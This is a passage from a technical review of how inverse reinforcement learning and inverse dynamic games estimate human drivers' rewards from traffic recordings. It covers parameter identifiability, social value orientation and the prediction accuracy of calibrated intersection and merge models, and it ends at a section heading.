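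Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning deals with both problems by giving every possible path a probability:

*P*(path) = exp(*R*(path)) / *Z*

*R* is the path's total reward, and *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all paths the driver could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. The reward is a weighted sum of features, measurable properties of the path such as its delay or closeness to other cars. Of all the probability distributions with the same average features, this one requires the fewest other assumptions about what drivers prefer.

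Suppose a through driver has three options when another car wants to merge. The driver loses 1 point of reward per second of delay and *w* points per unit of closeness, and the modeller wants to find *w*.

| Plan | Delay | Closeness | Probability if *w* = 1 | Probability if *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 s | 2 | 42% | 27% |
| Ease off | 1 s | 1 | 42% | 45% |
| Brake | 3 s | 0 | 16% | 27% |

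If *w* is 1, the model predicts an average closeness of 1.27. Suppose the recorded drivers in this situation had an average closeness of 1.0. They kept further away than the model predicts, so *w* must be higher. When *w* is 1.5, the predicted average matches the recorded 1.0 exactly, so the fitting stops.

With several features, the program adjusts all the weights at once, each in proportion to the difference between the recorded and predicted averages of its feature. This procedure also finds the weights that make the recorded paths most probable.

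*Z* is hard to compute because a driver has infinitely many possible paths. Huang and colleagues approximate it with a sample of smooth five-second curves that end in the current lane or a neighbouring one at various speeds. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020), Wu, Sun and colleagues generate paths around obstacles and then add speed profiles for both yielding and passing.

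The estimate depends on the choice of sample. If the program in the example generated two nearly identical versions of "keep speed", it would count that plan twice, and *w* would have to rise from 1.5 to 1.85 to match the same recordings. Wu and colleagues reduce this bias by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling so that each bin holds about the same number of paths.

They also learn one reward for all drivers, which they describe as an average over the recordings. Huang and colleagues compared a shared reward with rewards fitted to each driver separately. For each prediction, they took the three most likely paths and measured the distance between the best one and the driver's real position after five seconds. The average error was 2.31 metres with the shared reward and 1.75 metres with the personal ones.

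Some of that improvement may come from how Huang and colleagues divided the data. They cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded section into 50 five-second pieces. Without overlap, these would take 250 seconds, so the pieces overlap heavily, and those used to test a personal reward can contain much of the same driving as those used to learn it. The shared reward was tested on drivers it had not been fitted to.

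### What is lost when the other cars cannot react

The reward of a path that a driver did not take depends on what the other cars would have done. The simplest way to estimate this is to replay their recorded motion. Replayed cars cannot respond to a new plan, so *MPCFormer* (2025), which calls them "non-reactive", instead uses a traffic simulator calibrated to NGSIM for its evaluation.

Replay can misrepresent a merge in two ways. Suppose a through driver eased off when a merging car moved over. The replayed through car also eases off in the alternatives where the merging car waits, although a real driver would have no reason to. And if the merging car moves over a second earlier than it really did, the replayed car may drive into it. The program then discards the earlier merge as a crash, although the through driver could have braked. With the bolder alternatives missing from *Z*, the path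 the merging driver chose looks bolder by comparison, and the estimated weight on safety is too low.

To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues ran their method both with replayed cars and with cars that could brake. In the second version, a car followed its recorded path until the gap to the car ahead became too short and then switched to the intelligent driver model. The table gives the average errors in metres.

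| | Data used for fitting | Data used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal rewards, cars replayed** | 1.43 | 1.88 |
| **Personal rewards, cars react** | 1.49 | 1.82 |
| **Shared reward, cars replayed** | 1.90 | 2.39 |
| **Shared reward, cars react** | 1.95 | 2.33 |

In both comparisons, replay fit the data better but predicted less accurately. The differences are only about six centimetres, perhaps because most highway driving involves little negotiation. The reacting cars also followed a formula instead of maximizing rewards of their own.

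Replay is valid, however, in an open-loop Nash game, where a best response by definition takes the other drivers' plans as fixed. In the earlier two-car game, driver 1's best response satisfies *u*₁ = 1 − *b u*₂, where *u* is how hard each driver presses for the gap and *b* is how much they get in each other's way. If the recordings show both drivers at 0.4, then *b* = (1 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1.5. The modeller can take driver 2's choice from the recording, so there is no need to solve the game.

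This method works only if the measurements are exact and drivers take one another's plans as given. A driver who edges forward to make someone yield is trying to change the other driver's plan. The method also can't forecast, because it replays the other cars' recorded paths, and their future paths haven't been recorded yet.

### Fitting everyone's rewards together

Solving an inverse game means finding a set of rewards, one per driver, that would make the recorded behaviour an equilibrium. As in the 2007 merging game of Liu and colleagues, the inner problem is to solve the game for trial rewards, and the outer problem is to adjust those rewards to fit the recordings. The inner problem is much harder when each driver chooses a whole trajectory instead of one of two actions.

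The most direct method tries some weights, solves the game, measures the error and tries again. It works with any solver, but every trial requires a complete solution. A faster method inserts the recorded paths into the conditions that an equilibrium must satisfy, and chooses the weights for which the paths violate those conditions least. This avoids solving the game, but it requires every car's position, speed and controls, and it treats the measurements as exact.

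Suppose the two drivers in the example both chose 0.4, but the camera recorded 0.45 for driver 1 and 0.35 for driver 2. Driver 1's condition then gives *b* = 1.57, while driver 2's gives 1.44. A modeller who knows that *b* is the same for both can look for the equilibrium closest to the two measurements. In that equilibrium both drivers choose 0.4, which gives the correct value of 1.5. Errors rarely cancel exactly, as they do here, but requiring the paths to form an equilibrium helps to separate the drivers' behaviour from measurement noise.

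Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, apply this idea to whole trajectories. They estimate the weights *θ* and the true paths *x* together from the noisy observations *y*:

maximise *p*(*y* | *x*) over *θ* and *x*, subject to *x* being an open-loop equilibrium for *θ*

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the observations if the cars followed *x*. If the observation errors are Gaussian with equal variance, maximising it means minimising the squared distance between the observed and estimated positions. The observations don't need to include the cars' speeds, because the equations of motion and the equilibrium conditions help to infer them. Only the ratios between a driver's weights affect the best response, so each driver's weights must add up to 1.

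The unknown weights multiply the unknown paths, so the solver can get stuck at a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess. Peters and colleagues first ignore the game and find physically possible paths that fit the observations, then start the solver from those paths. They also impose only the zero-slope condition, which a plan can meet without being a best response.

They tested the method on a simulated encounter between two vehicles, using 880 noisy recordings of 25 seconds each. In 104 cases, the faster method, which takes the paths as given, produced weights for which no equilibrium could be computed. Without data on the cars' speeds, this rose to 218. The new method had no such failures and recovered the true weights more accurately. It also did better in a simulated highway scene with five cars.

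In these tests the simulated drivers always played an equilibrium of the kind of game the method assumes. Real drivers may not, and nobody knows their true weights, so the results show that the method works despite noise but not that it recovers what real drivers want. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to interactions that are still under way, again in simulation. A car could then estimate other drivers' weights and forecast their motion at the same time.

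### Games with noisy choices

An exact equilibrium assumes that every driver chooses optimally, so when a driver brakes a little late, the fitted model has to treat the delay as measurement error or as a preference. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the maximum-entropy approach to games with several players, including open-loop and feedback games. In *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021) defined an equilibrium in which the players' choices are themselves noisy.

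In this game, the probability of a driver's action is proportional to exp(−expected cost). The expected cost depends on the probabilities of the other drivers' actions, which depend in turn on the first driver's. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that are consistent with one another. This is a version of quantal response equilibrium for continuous motion.

To learn the weights, Mehr and colleagues simulate many noisy equilibrium paths, compare one driver's average features with those in the recordings, and adjust that driver's weights. They then simulate the game again before moving on to the next driver, because changing one driver's weights affects how everyone behaves.

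Mehr and colleagues applied the method to 87 merges at a single on-ramp in China, from the INTERACTION recordings. Each merge involved a merging car, the car behind it on the highway and the car in front. The game treated the first two as players, with nine weights each, and the car in front as a moving obstacle. They compared the game with the intelligent driver model, which they fitted to the same merges, and with a method that learns each driver's cost function separately and treats all other cars as obstacles.

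| Average over the merges | Recorded | Game | Intelligent driver model | Others as obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Speed of following car (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Distance from car in front to merging car (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Distance from merging car to following car (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

The game predicted the cars' positions better than the method without interaction and about as well as the intelligent driver model. It was the most accurate on both speeds but the least accurate on both distances, even though one would expect a model of interaction to help most with spacing. Mehr and colleagues attribute this to the greater uncertainty of the distances. They tested the weights on the same merges they had learned them from, all in slow traffic on one ramp.

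### Training a neural network through the game

All the methods so far estimate a driver's weights from driving that has already happened. Geiger and Straehle train a neural network to predict the weights from the first part of a driver's path. A game solver then uses those weights to forecast the rest of the path.

To train the network, they need to know how a small change in its weights would move the equilibrium, which they can calculate from the equilibrium conditions without solving the game again. In the two-car game, both drivers choose *u* = 1/(1 + *b*), so *u* changes with *b* at the rate −1/(1 + *b*)². If *b* is 0.5, the equilibrium is 0.667 and the rate is −0.44. If the recordings show 0.6, *b* should rise by about 0.067/0.44 = 0.15. The new equilibrium is 0.606, and another small correction brings it closer to 0.6. For whole trajectories, the same calculation uses matrices of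 derivatives, and training uses the result to adjust the network's weights.

The calculation needs a single equilibrium, but a merge usually has at least two. Geiger and Straehle therefore divide the possible joint plans by who goes first and when the merge takes place. Their game is a potential game, and within each part the potential has only one peak, which the solver can find reliably. A separate network estimates how likely each part is, so the method learns both the rewards and the choice among equilibria from data.

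The weight on the distance between cars is the same in every scene, while the network predicts the other weights for each driver. This limits how much the model can explain by giving each driver a different degree of caution. On merges kept out of training, the better of the model's two versions was more accurate than two purely neural predictors, but Geiger and Straehle warn that 25 merges from one dataset and 23 from the other are weak evidence.

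### Calibrating 819 drivers at four intersections

Khakpour and colleagues used the black-box method on much more data. They divided the Foggy Bottom recordings into cases, each following one vehicle through an intersection. A case normally starts three seconds before that vehicle enters the intersection and ends two seconds after it leaves. It also includes up to five nearby vehicles as players, if the recording shows them for the whole period. Of the 412 usable cases, they used 370, with 819 vehicles in total, for calibration and kept the rest for testing.

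The fit of each vehicle is its time-aligned position error:

*E* = √(average over time steps of (distance between simulated and recorded position)²)

The error is measured between positions at the same instant, so it depends on timing as well as path. A car that follows exactly the right path at 8 m/s but runs one second late has an error of about 8 metres.

Solving a game takes seconds, so the researchers could not try every combination of ten parameters. They used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of the error from the trials so far, including how uncertain that estimate is in untested regions. The next trial goes where the expected improvement is greatest. For each case, the calibration works as follows:

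1. Choose one driver and keep everyone else's parameters fixed.
2. Try 28 sets of values for that driver, 8 spread across the allowed ranges and 20 chosen by the optimiser. Solve the whole game again for each set.
3. Keep the best set if it lowers the average error of all the drivers in the case, and move on to the next driver.
4. After every driver has had a turn, repeat the round once.

That makes 56 solutions per driver, or about 46,000 for all 819. The procedure fits one driver at a time, but each trial recalculates everybody's motion, so the fit reflects when a parameter improves one car's path but worsens another's. The procedure can still miss an improvement that requires two drivers' parameters to change together. For a driver with no other player within 20 metres, the gap weight, conflict weight and perception delay stay at default values, because they would have almost no effect.

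The calibrated game reproduced the recorded paths with a mean error of 1.00 metre. Calibrating nine parameters of the rule-based simulator SUMO with the same procedure gave a mean error of 1.46 metres. Part of the difference may come from a term in the game's cost function that draws each car towards its recorded final position, since SUMO's driver model has no such term.

Some of the estimates are plausible. Drivers turning left at traffic lights had a median desired speed of 6.1 m/s, compared with 7.3 m/s for those going straight. Others are harder to interpret. Drivers turning right had the highest desired speed, 8.6 m/s, but also the highest steering weight, which slows a car in a curve. A driver who wants to go fast but dislikes sideways force can take a turn at about the same speed as a slower driver who does not mind it, and this kind of ambiguity means the recordings do not fully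 determine several of the parameters.

The median perception delay was 1.31 seconds, but the middle half of drivers ranged from 0.59 to 2.26 seconds. Such a wide range probably reflects more than reaction times, because a driver who was looking elsewhere or had already decided to go would also get a long delay in this model.

### Why a good fit is not yet a good prediction

In calibration, the game is given each car's final position and heading from the recording, and the time at which the car reached them, which nobody would know in advance. Suppose a driver covers 40 metres in eight seconds, at 4 m/s for the first half of that time and 6 m/s for the second. A straight line at a constant 5 m/s, with no model of the driver, starts and ends in the right place and has a root-mean-square error of only 2.3 metres. Without the end point, someone who assumed that the driver would continue at 4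 m/s would be 8 metres off at the end.

The final positions can also show which car went first. If one car ends beyond the crossing point and the other is still short of it, their positions largely determine which of the two equilibria applies. The game's mean error was 7.42 metres for vehicles outside the calibration when it was given only their routes and initial states.

The parameters are also fitted to very little data per driver. A typical case lasts about eight seconds, which gives 80 positions, but they are far from independent. Khakpour and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between errors at successive time steps, so a model that is half a metre behind at one moment is almost certain to be about half a metre behind a tenth of a second later. With up to ten adjustable parameters, the game can fit peculiarities of one trip that are little help in predicting the next.

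Including the perception delay, for example, reduced the error from 0.93 to 0.88 metres among the 521 drivers with another player nearby. Without the delay or any of the interaction terms, the error was 1.03 metres. Both differences were statistically significant. But neither the delay nor the interaction terms made a significant difference when the researchers gave new drivers the average parameters of their group, and the researchers set the delay to zero for those forecasts.

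A close fit also does not show that drivers play a Nash equilibrium. Khakpour and colleagues used the same costs and procedure to calibrate their version with fixed predictions, and another in which all the drivers minimise their total cost as a team. The errors were 1.03 and 1.05 metres, compared with 1.00 for the game. With ten parameters to adjust for each driver, all three models can reproduce the recordings almost equally well, despite their different assumptions about how people respond to one another.

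## What the recordings cannot determine

Even within a single model, very different parameter values can produce the same driving. A parameter is called identifiable if the recordings can determine its value. When they cannot, calibration still returns a number, which is easy to mistake for a finding about drivers.

### Different rewards, same driving

Multiplying a driver's whole reward by a positive constant does not change the driver's best responses, just as the cheapest product stays the cheapest when a shop lists its prices in cents. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this ambiguity superficial because the two rewards lead to the same choices in every environment. Ambiguity matters more when two rewards lead to the same choices only in the situations that someone has observed.

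This can happen when terms overlap. In the earlier two-car game, each driver chose a number for how hard to press for the gap, and would choose 1 on an empty road. Suppose the modeller also has to estimate that empty-road value, *a*. Driver 1's best response is then *u*₁ = *a* − *b u*₂, where *b* is how much the drivers get in each other's way. If the recordings show both drivers at 0.4, every row of the table fits driver 1 perfectly.

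| *a* | *b* | Recorded merge | Empty road | Other driver presses at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The driver in the top row is in a hurry but gives way easily, while the one in the bottom row ignores the other car. Watching the same driver on an empty road would show which description is right. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a few of them to remove this kind of ambiguity. But their proof is for a single agent that always acts optimally, and traffic researchers can't redesign a junction and send the same driver through it again.

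Without such variety, collecting more data may not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that some changes to a reward leave behaviour the same, however rich the data. For example, the modeller might add one point for every metre a car gets closer to its exit. All paths between the same start and exit then earn the same number of extra points, so the driver's choice doesn't change.

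Recordings also cannot be used to estimate a term that is never active. For example, a driver with nobody ahead does not show how closely they like to follow. Treiber and Kesting (2013), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, fitted the intelligent driver model to a car in congested German city traffic and got a desired speed of about 1,000 km/h. The driver never had a free road, so any sufficiently high value fit equally well. Treiber and Kesting advise setting such parameters to a fixed value instead of calibrating them. When they did so, the other estimates hardly changed.

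Prior assumptions about plausible values do not supply the information missing from the recordings. In *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022), a vague assumption left the desired speed undetermined, and a strong one gave an estimate close to the assumed value.

Measurement error adds to the problem. In *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021) studied four car-following models, including the intelligent driver model. In theory, exact measurements of the gap determine the parameters of all four under almost any starting conditions. But when they allowed for small measurement errors in a specific experiment, they found, for each model, different parameter values that produced nearly the same motion. For example, one driver may want a gap of 2 metres plus the distance covered in 1.9 seconds, and another 4 metres plus the distance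 covered in 1.7 seconds. At speeds between 9 and 11 m/s, these gaps differ by at most 20 centimetres.

Games have even more unknowns. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2025) works out which cost functions produce a given equilibrium when motion is linear and costs are quadratic. Even someone who knew every driver's feedback rule exactly could not single out one cost function. For two cars with four state variables and two controls each, the method gives 18 equations per driver at each time step, with 74 unknowns, or 46 after removing duplicates. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in games with random disturbances and no fixed end. It also notes that costs that reproduce the observed equilibrium may allow other equilibria.

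In their intersection game, Khakpour and colleagues avoid most of these unknowns by choosing the cost terms in advance and keeping each driver's ten parameters constant. Their estimates therefore depend on which terms they chose.

Safety rules create a further ambiguity. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) points out that a sharp turn may reflect either the path a driver wants or a collision rule that forces the car off that path. If the other car were absent, only the driver who wanted to turn sharply would still do so. Ren and Kamgarpour also tested how well fitted costs carry over to cars that move slightly differently, by adding errors of equal size to the costs and the equations of motion in a simulated crossing with three cars. Small errors had a proportionate effect, but at the largest error they illustrate, 0.1, the cars no longer followed the original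 crossing paths.

### Testing the ten parameters

Khakpour and colleagues checked which of their parameters the recordings determine. For 120 vehicles from the calibration cases, they set one parameter at a time to nine values across its allowed range, kept the others at their calibrated values, and solved the game again each time. A parameter counts as not identifiable for a vehicle if the position error fails to rise by at least 5 centimetres or 5%, whichever is larger, on either side of the calibrated value.

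The last two columns show how much the error varied across the nine values for the median vehicle, first with the end point and arrival time given, as in calibration, and then without them, as in prediction.

| Parameter | Vehicles tested | Not identifiable | Variation in error, end given | Variation in error, end not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed weight | 120 | 0% | 1.92 m | 0.96 m |
| Destination weight | 120 | 5% | 1.49 m | 1.77 m |
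| Acceleration weight | 120 | 6% | 0.88 m | 0.94 m |
| Gap weight | 28 | 21% | 0.94 m | 1.61 m |
| Final speed weight | 120 | 23% | 0.28 m | 0.40 m |
| Desired speed | 120 | 37% | 0.29 m | 6.65 m |
| Steering weight | 120 | 50% | 0.15 m | 0.12 m |
| Perception delay | 68 | 50% | 0.08 m | 0.28 m |
| Conflict weight | 55 | 71% | 0.00 m | 0.06 m |
| Final heading weight | 120 | 96% | 0.00 m | 0.00 m |

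The recordings determine the speed, acceleration and destination weights for nearly all vehicles. They provide almost no information about the final heading weight, because the lane already fixes the direction in which a car leaves the junction. This matters little because the weight hardly affects predictions.

Desired speed is a bigger problem, because calibration gives weak evidence about it and predictions depend on it more than on any other parameter. In calibration, the known end point and arrival time largely fix the car's average speed, so the desired speed adds little to the fit.

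The conflict weight cannot be identified for 71% of the vehicles that had a conflict partner, because crossing cars in the recordings stayed far apart. Their median predicted separation was 9 to 13 metres, but the conflict term has a radius of only 3 metres. At 9 metres, each exponential in that term is about 1% of its maximum, and at 13 metres it is less than 0.01%. Whether the weight multiplies these small values by 10 or by 1,000 usually makes no visible difference to the path.

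Khakpour and colleagues also checked whether the conflict weight affected the closest distance between the cars, the time between one car leaving the shared space and the other arriving, or the position error around the closest approach. At least one of these measures changed with the weight for 53% of the vehicles, but only 11% had a measure on which one weight did better than the weights on both sides of it.

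The calibrated values are therefore weak evidence about how drivers behave. The median conflict weight for drivers going straight was 68 at traffic lights and 199 at the junction without them, but this does not establish that drivers are three times as wary where there are no lights. The search ran from 10 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, whose midpoint is 100, so arbitrary picks would also have a median near 100. Khakpour and colleagues call the differences descriptive, because few drivers at the junction without lights had anyone to interact with.

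The test may also understate the problem, because it changes one parameter at a time. In the two-car example, changing *b* while holding *a* at 1 makes the fit worse, so *b* would pass. Yet the table lists three pairs of *a* and *b* that fit perfectly.

### What the conflict weight does when cars get close

To test whether the undetermined weights matter, Khakpour and colleagues built 93 simulated conflicts from 12 recorded pairs of cars on crossing or merging routes. They shifted one car in time so that, if neither reacted, the two would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other, a much smaller gap than any in the recordings. The game controlled both cars, planning five seconds ahead and replanning every half second. Apart from the weight under test, each car had the average parameters of its group.

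| Conflict weight | Conflicts ending in a collision | Median smallest gap | Median peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | −0.15 m (overlap) | 2.5 m/s² |
| 32 | 47% | −0.01 m (overlap) | 2.6 m/s² |
| 100 | 43% | 0.39 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 316 | 28% | 0.93 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 1,000 | 12% | 2.11 m | 1.9 m/s² |

All five weights are within the range allowed in calibration and reproduce most drivers' recorded paths about equally well, but the share of collisions ranges from 48% to 12%. The cars also brake more gently with the highest weight, because they start adjusting earlier.

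The remaining collisions occur because the standard contact barrier's penalty is capped, so a brief overlap can be penalized less than hard braking. Khakpour and colleagues replaced it with a barrier shaped like the cars' actual outlines and made it 100 times stronger. They also set the conflict weight to 1,000 and the steering weight to 100. None of the 93 conflicts then ended in a collision, and the cars did not get stuck waiting for each other. In the hardest case, one car braked at the limit of 6 m/s² instead of hitting the other.

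None of the 93 runs had a collision, but they all come from the same 12 pairs of cars, so they are weaker evidence than 93 independent runs would be. Both new weights are at the top of their allowed ranges, so a wider search might have selected higher values. The stiffer barrier makes the game harder to solve, so more runs stopped at the iteration limit before converging.

### Choosing a weight instead of estimating it

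Khakpour and colleagues recommend estimating only the parameters that the recordings can determine and setting the conflict and steering weights from safety and comfort targets. Changing these two weights did not make the model less accurate. In cross-validation, which tests each group of drivers with parameters estimated from the others, the average position error fell from 7.45 to 7.29 metres.

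The justification for the remedy differs for each weight. Raising the steering weight from 0.1 to 100 lowers the median peak sideways acceleration in simulated turns from 4.05 to 1.89 m/s². In the recorded turns, the median is 1.59 m/s² and the middle half lie between 1.15 and 2.04 m/s². The recordings contain evidence about this weight in the cars' sideways acceleration, but hardly any in their positions. Using sideways acceleration to set the weight is therefore still calibration, with a better-chosen measure.

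The conflict weight has no such benchmark. Real drivers certainly don't crash in 43% of tight encounters, so a weight of 100 must be wrong for them, at least with the standard barrier. But the recordings don't show how early people brake in such encounters or how much room they leave. A weight of 1,000 is a design decision that makes the simulated drivers safe. The game is therefore calibrated for ordinary crossings, but its behaviour in near-collisions depends largely on what its designers chose.

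The simulator may be adequate for studying delays at a junction, but if a city used it to estimate how many crashes a new road layout would cause, the answer would depend heavily on a weight chosen to prevent crashes. The same weight could be dangerous in a self-driving car that uses the game to predict what human drivers will do. A modeled driver with a conflict weight of 1,000 makes room early, so the car might pull out in front of a real driver who brakes late or not at all. The car's designers should also consider lower weights.

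A better solution is to record closer encounters. Khakpour and colleagues plan to do this to make the conflict weight and the perception delay identifiable.

### Trait, situation or error in the reward

Social value orientation has the same limitation. A driver's angle *φ* affects behaviour only if the driver's actions can change the other driver's reward, so an altruist and an egoist drive alike when the other car is far away.

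Schwarting and colleagues showed this in a simulated merge in which the other driver's true angle was 80 degrees, close to that of a pure altruist. Before the cars interacted, the estimate of this angle was inaccurate and very uncertain. It moved quickly to the true value as the merging car neared the end of its lane, then drifted away again after the merge. A self-driving car therefore gets an accurate estimate of how cooperative a driver is only once the merge is under way, although the estimate would be more useful beforehand.

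In that simulation, the other driver really did have an angle. With real drivers, an estimated angle may instead reflect an error in the reward. Suppose a through driver eases off by *m* m/s to let someone merge. This costs the driver *km*²/2 in comfort, gains them *sm* in safety, and gains the merging driver *m*. The driver's utility is

cos *φ* × (*sm* − *km*²/2) + sin *φ* × *m*

and it is highest when *m* = (*s* + tan *φ*)/*k*. Four very different drivers then ease off by exactly 1 m/s:

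| Driver | Angle *φ* | Own safety *s* | Discomfort *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 45° | 0 | 1 |
| Less prosocial, minds braking less | 27° | 0 | 0.5 |
| Egoistic, values own safety | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| Competitive, very afraid of a crash | −45° | 2 | 1 |

If the modeller underestimates how much drivers value their own safety, a frightened competitive driver will look considerate.

*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives each driver a set of personal reward weights and one of four social value orientations. In its example, two highway drivers have the same personal weights, but the prosocial one may slow down or change lanes for a merging car. Someone who only sees a driver slow down cannot tell whether the orientation or the weights caused it.

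Psychologists avoid this problem by setting the payoffs themselves. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes a standard test in which a person makes 24 choices about how to divide payoffs with someone else. The researchers know every payoff, so only the angle is unknown, whereas in traffic the payoffs are also estimates.

Driving researchers nevertheless often adopt the psychological interpretation. *RACE-SM* (2024), for example, which describes a merging controller, calls social value orientation an interpersonal trait. The results of Schwarting and colleagues point more towards the situation. In 92 recorded merges, they found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already on the highway. But everyone who enters a highway has to merge, so competitive people are unlikely to be more common on ramps. Merging drivers are running out of road, so they have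 a reason to push in. If the learned reward gives that urgency too little weight, the model will overestimate how competitive they are.

Letting the angle change during a merge improved the predictions, but a parameter that can vary from moment to moment can also compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. If the angle were a trait, a driver who was competitive when merging should also be reluctant to let others in. The NGSIM recordings rarely show the same driver in both roles, because they cover only about a minute of each person's driving.

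## How accurately calibrated games predict human drivers

An estimated social value orientation may help predict what a driver does in the next few seconds, even if it reveals little about the driver's character. Researchers compare the model's forecasts with what drivers did next to test whether the estimate helps and whether the game itself improves the predictions.

### Ninety-two highway merges

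Schwarting and colleagues tested their game on 92 merges into congested traffic from the NGSIM recordings. They compared four ways of predicting the cars' paths. In the baseline, each driver plans the best path for themselves and treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The second method is a Nash game in which every driver is egoistic. The other two add an SVO angle for each driver, either fixed for the whole merge or re-estimated during it.

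The article gives squared position errors relative to the baseline. The last column gives their square roots, which show how much the error shrinks when measured as a distance.

| Prediction method | Relative squared error | Relative distance error |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Game, egoistic drivers | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| Game, best fixed angle | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Game, angle re-estimated | 0.753 | 0.87 |

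The 25% reduction in error that the article highlights is in squared error. Measured as a distance, the error falls by about 13%. The game alone accounts for about a fifth of the reduction in squared error, and the SVO angle accounts for the rest.

The best fixed SVO angle is the constant value that works best over a whole interaction, and it can differ from one merge to the next. A car could hardly know that value before the merge was over, so the 0.821 measures how well the model can fit a merge more than how well it can forecast one. The re-estimated angle is closer to a real forecast because a self-driving car could estimate it in the same way during a merge. The program compares the driver's motion so far with the paths it would expect at different angles, and uses the angle that matches best to predict what comes next.

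But this gives the game information about each driver that the baseline never uses. Suppose a through driver has begun to slow down. The baseline assumes a typical driver, so it predicts that the car will speed up again. A model that adjusts any suitable parameter to the driver's recent motion would account for the slowing, whether that parameter represents concern for others, preferred speed or caution. The comparison does not include a fairer baseline that also has one adjustable number per driver. It therefore supports adapting the model to each driver, but is weaker evidence that concern for others is the right parameter to adapt.

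Schwarting and colleagues also learned the drivers' rewards from NGSIM, and they don't state in the main text whether they excluded the 92 merges from that data. If they included them, the reported errors would understate the errors for new drivers, though the ranking might still hold.

The finding that merging drivers are more competitive than others was statistically significant (*p* < 0.002). Even if this is due to the situation rather than the driver's character, software could use it for prediction by assuming a more competitive angle for a car on a ramp before seeing how its driver behaves. The four-way comparison does not test whether this would improve predictions.

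### Five models at four intersections

Khakpour and colleagues ran a stricter test of their intersection game. They set aside 42 of their cases, with 96 vehicles, and predicted each vehicle's whole path from its initial state. The game cannot be calibrated to a driver who has not been observed before, so they gave each vehicle the average parameters of its group. They grouped vehicles by whether they were turning left, turning right or going straight, and by whether the junction had traffic lights.

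The comparison covers five models. Three use the same costs: the Nash game, the independent version with fixed predictions of the other drivers, and the cooperative version in which all drivers minimise the sum of their costs. The fourth is the inverse reinforcement learning method of Wu and colleagues, with one reward for all drivers, and the fifth is the rule-based simulator SUMO. Every model received the same information. The table gives the average position error in metres, over windows that lasted 8.4 seconds on average. A nearby partner is another player within 20 metres with whom the driver might interact.

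| Model | End point known | Route only | Route only, partner nearby | Route only, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 4.33 | 7.42 | 8.11 | 6.37 |
| Independent | 4.41 | 7.79 | 8.68 | 6.42 |
| Cooperative | 4.09 | 7.91 | 8.87 | 6.44 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 4.16 | 8.03 | 8.36 | 7.53 |
| SUMO | 4.10 | 11.69 | 12.96 | 9.76 |

When the models were given each car's end point but not its arrival time, they did not differ significantly in position error. The end point determines most of the motion. When they were given only the route, the game had the lowest error.

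The game's largest advantages are over SUMO and inverse reinforcement learning, but they are poor evidence for game theory because both remain large for cars with no other car nearby, where there is little interaction to model. For those cars, the game beat SUMO by 3.39 metres and inverse reinforcement learning by 1.16 metres. For cars with another car nearby, its advantage over inverse reinforcement learning was only 0.25 metres. Much of the difference must come from something else, such as the cost terms or how the models generate speeds.

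The comparison with the independent version is more informative because the two models differ only in whether a driver's plan accounts for how the others will respond. They share their equations of motion, cost terms, solver, starting guess and iteration limit. Khakpour and colleagues calibrated each model separately, so neither had an advantage in calibration.

To measure that difference on more data, the researchers divided the 370 calibration cases into ten parts and predicted each part with parameters estimated from the other nine. The game's average error over all 819 vehicles was 7.45 metres, compared with 7.78 for the independent version. The advantage of 0.33 metres has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.44. It was 0.47 metres for the 521 vehicles with a partner nearby and 0.07 for the rest, as one would expect if the advantage comes from the interaction.

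The effect is real but small, about 4% of the error overall and 6% for interacting vehicles. It may also depend on how crudely drivers in the independent version predict each other. Each driver expects every other car to head for its destination at its preferred speed and ignore everyone else. This forecast is often wrong at a busy junction, because the other cars also brake for traffic. An independent model with better one-way forecasts might predict human drivers almost as well as the full game, but the study does not test this.

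The cooperative version also links the drivers' plans, but the game's predictions were 0.32 metres more accurate. For two cars, minimising the total cost amounts to giving both drivers an SVO angle of 45 degrees. At these junctions, treating every driver as egoistic therefore predicted better than treating every driver as prosocial. This is compatible with the results from the 92 merges, where the angle could differ between drivers. Khakpour and colleagues did not test separate angles for each driver or any angle between 0 and 45 degrees.

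All the test cases come from the same four junctions as the calibration data, recorded in the evening rush hour. The results therefore apply to new drivers at those junctions. Khakpour and colleagues plan to test the game at other sites.

### Why the errors are so large

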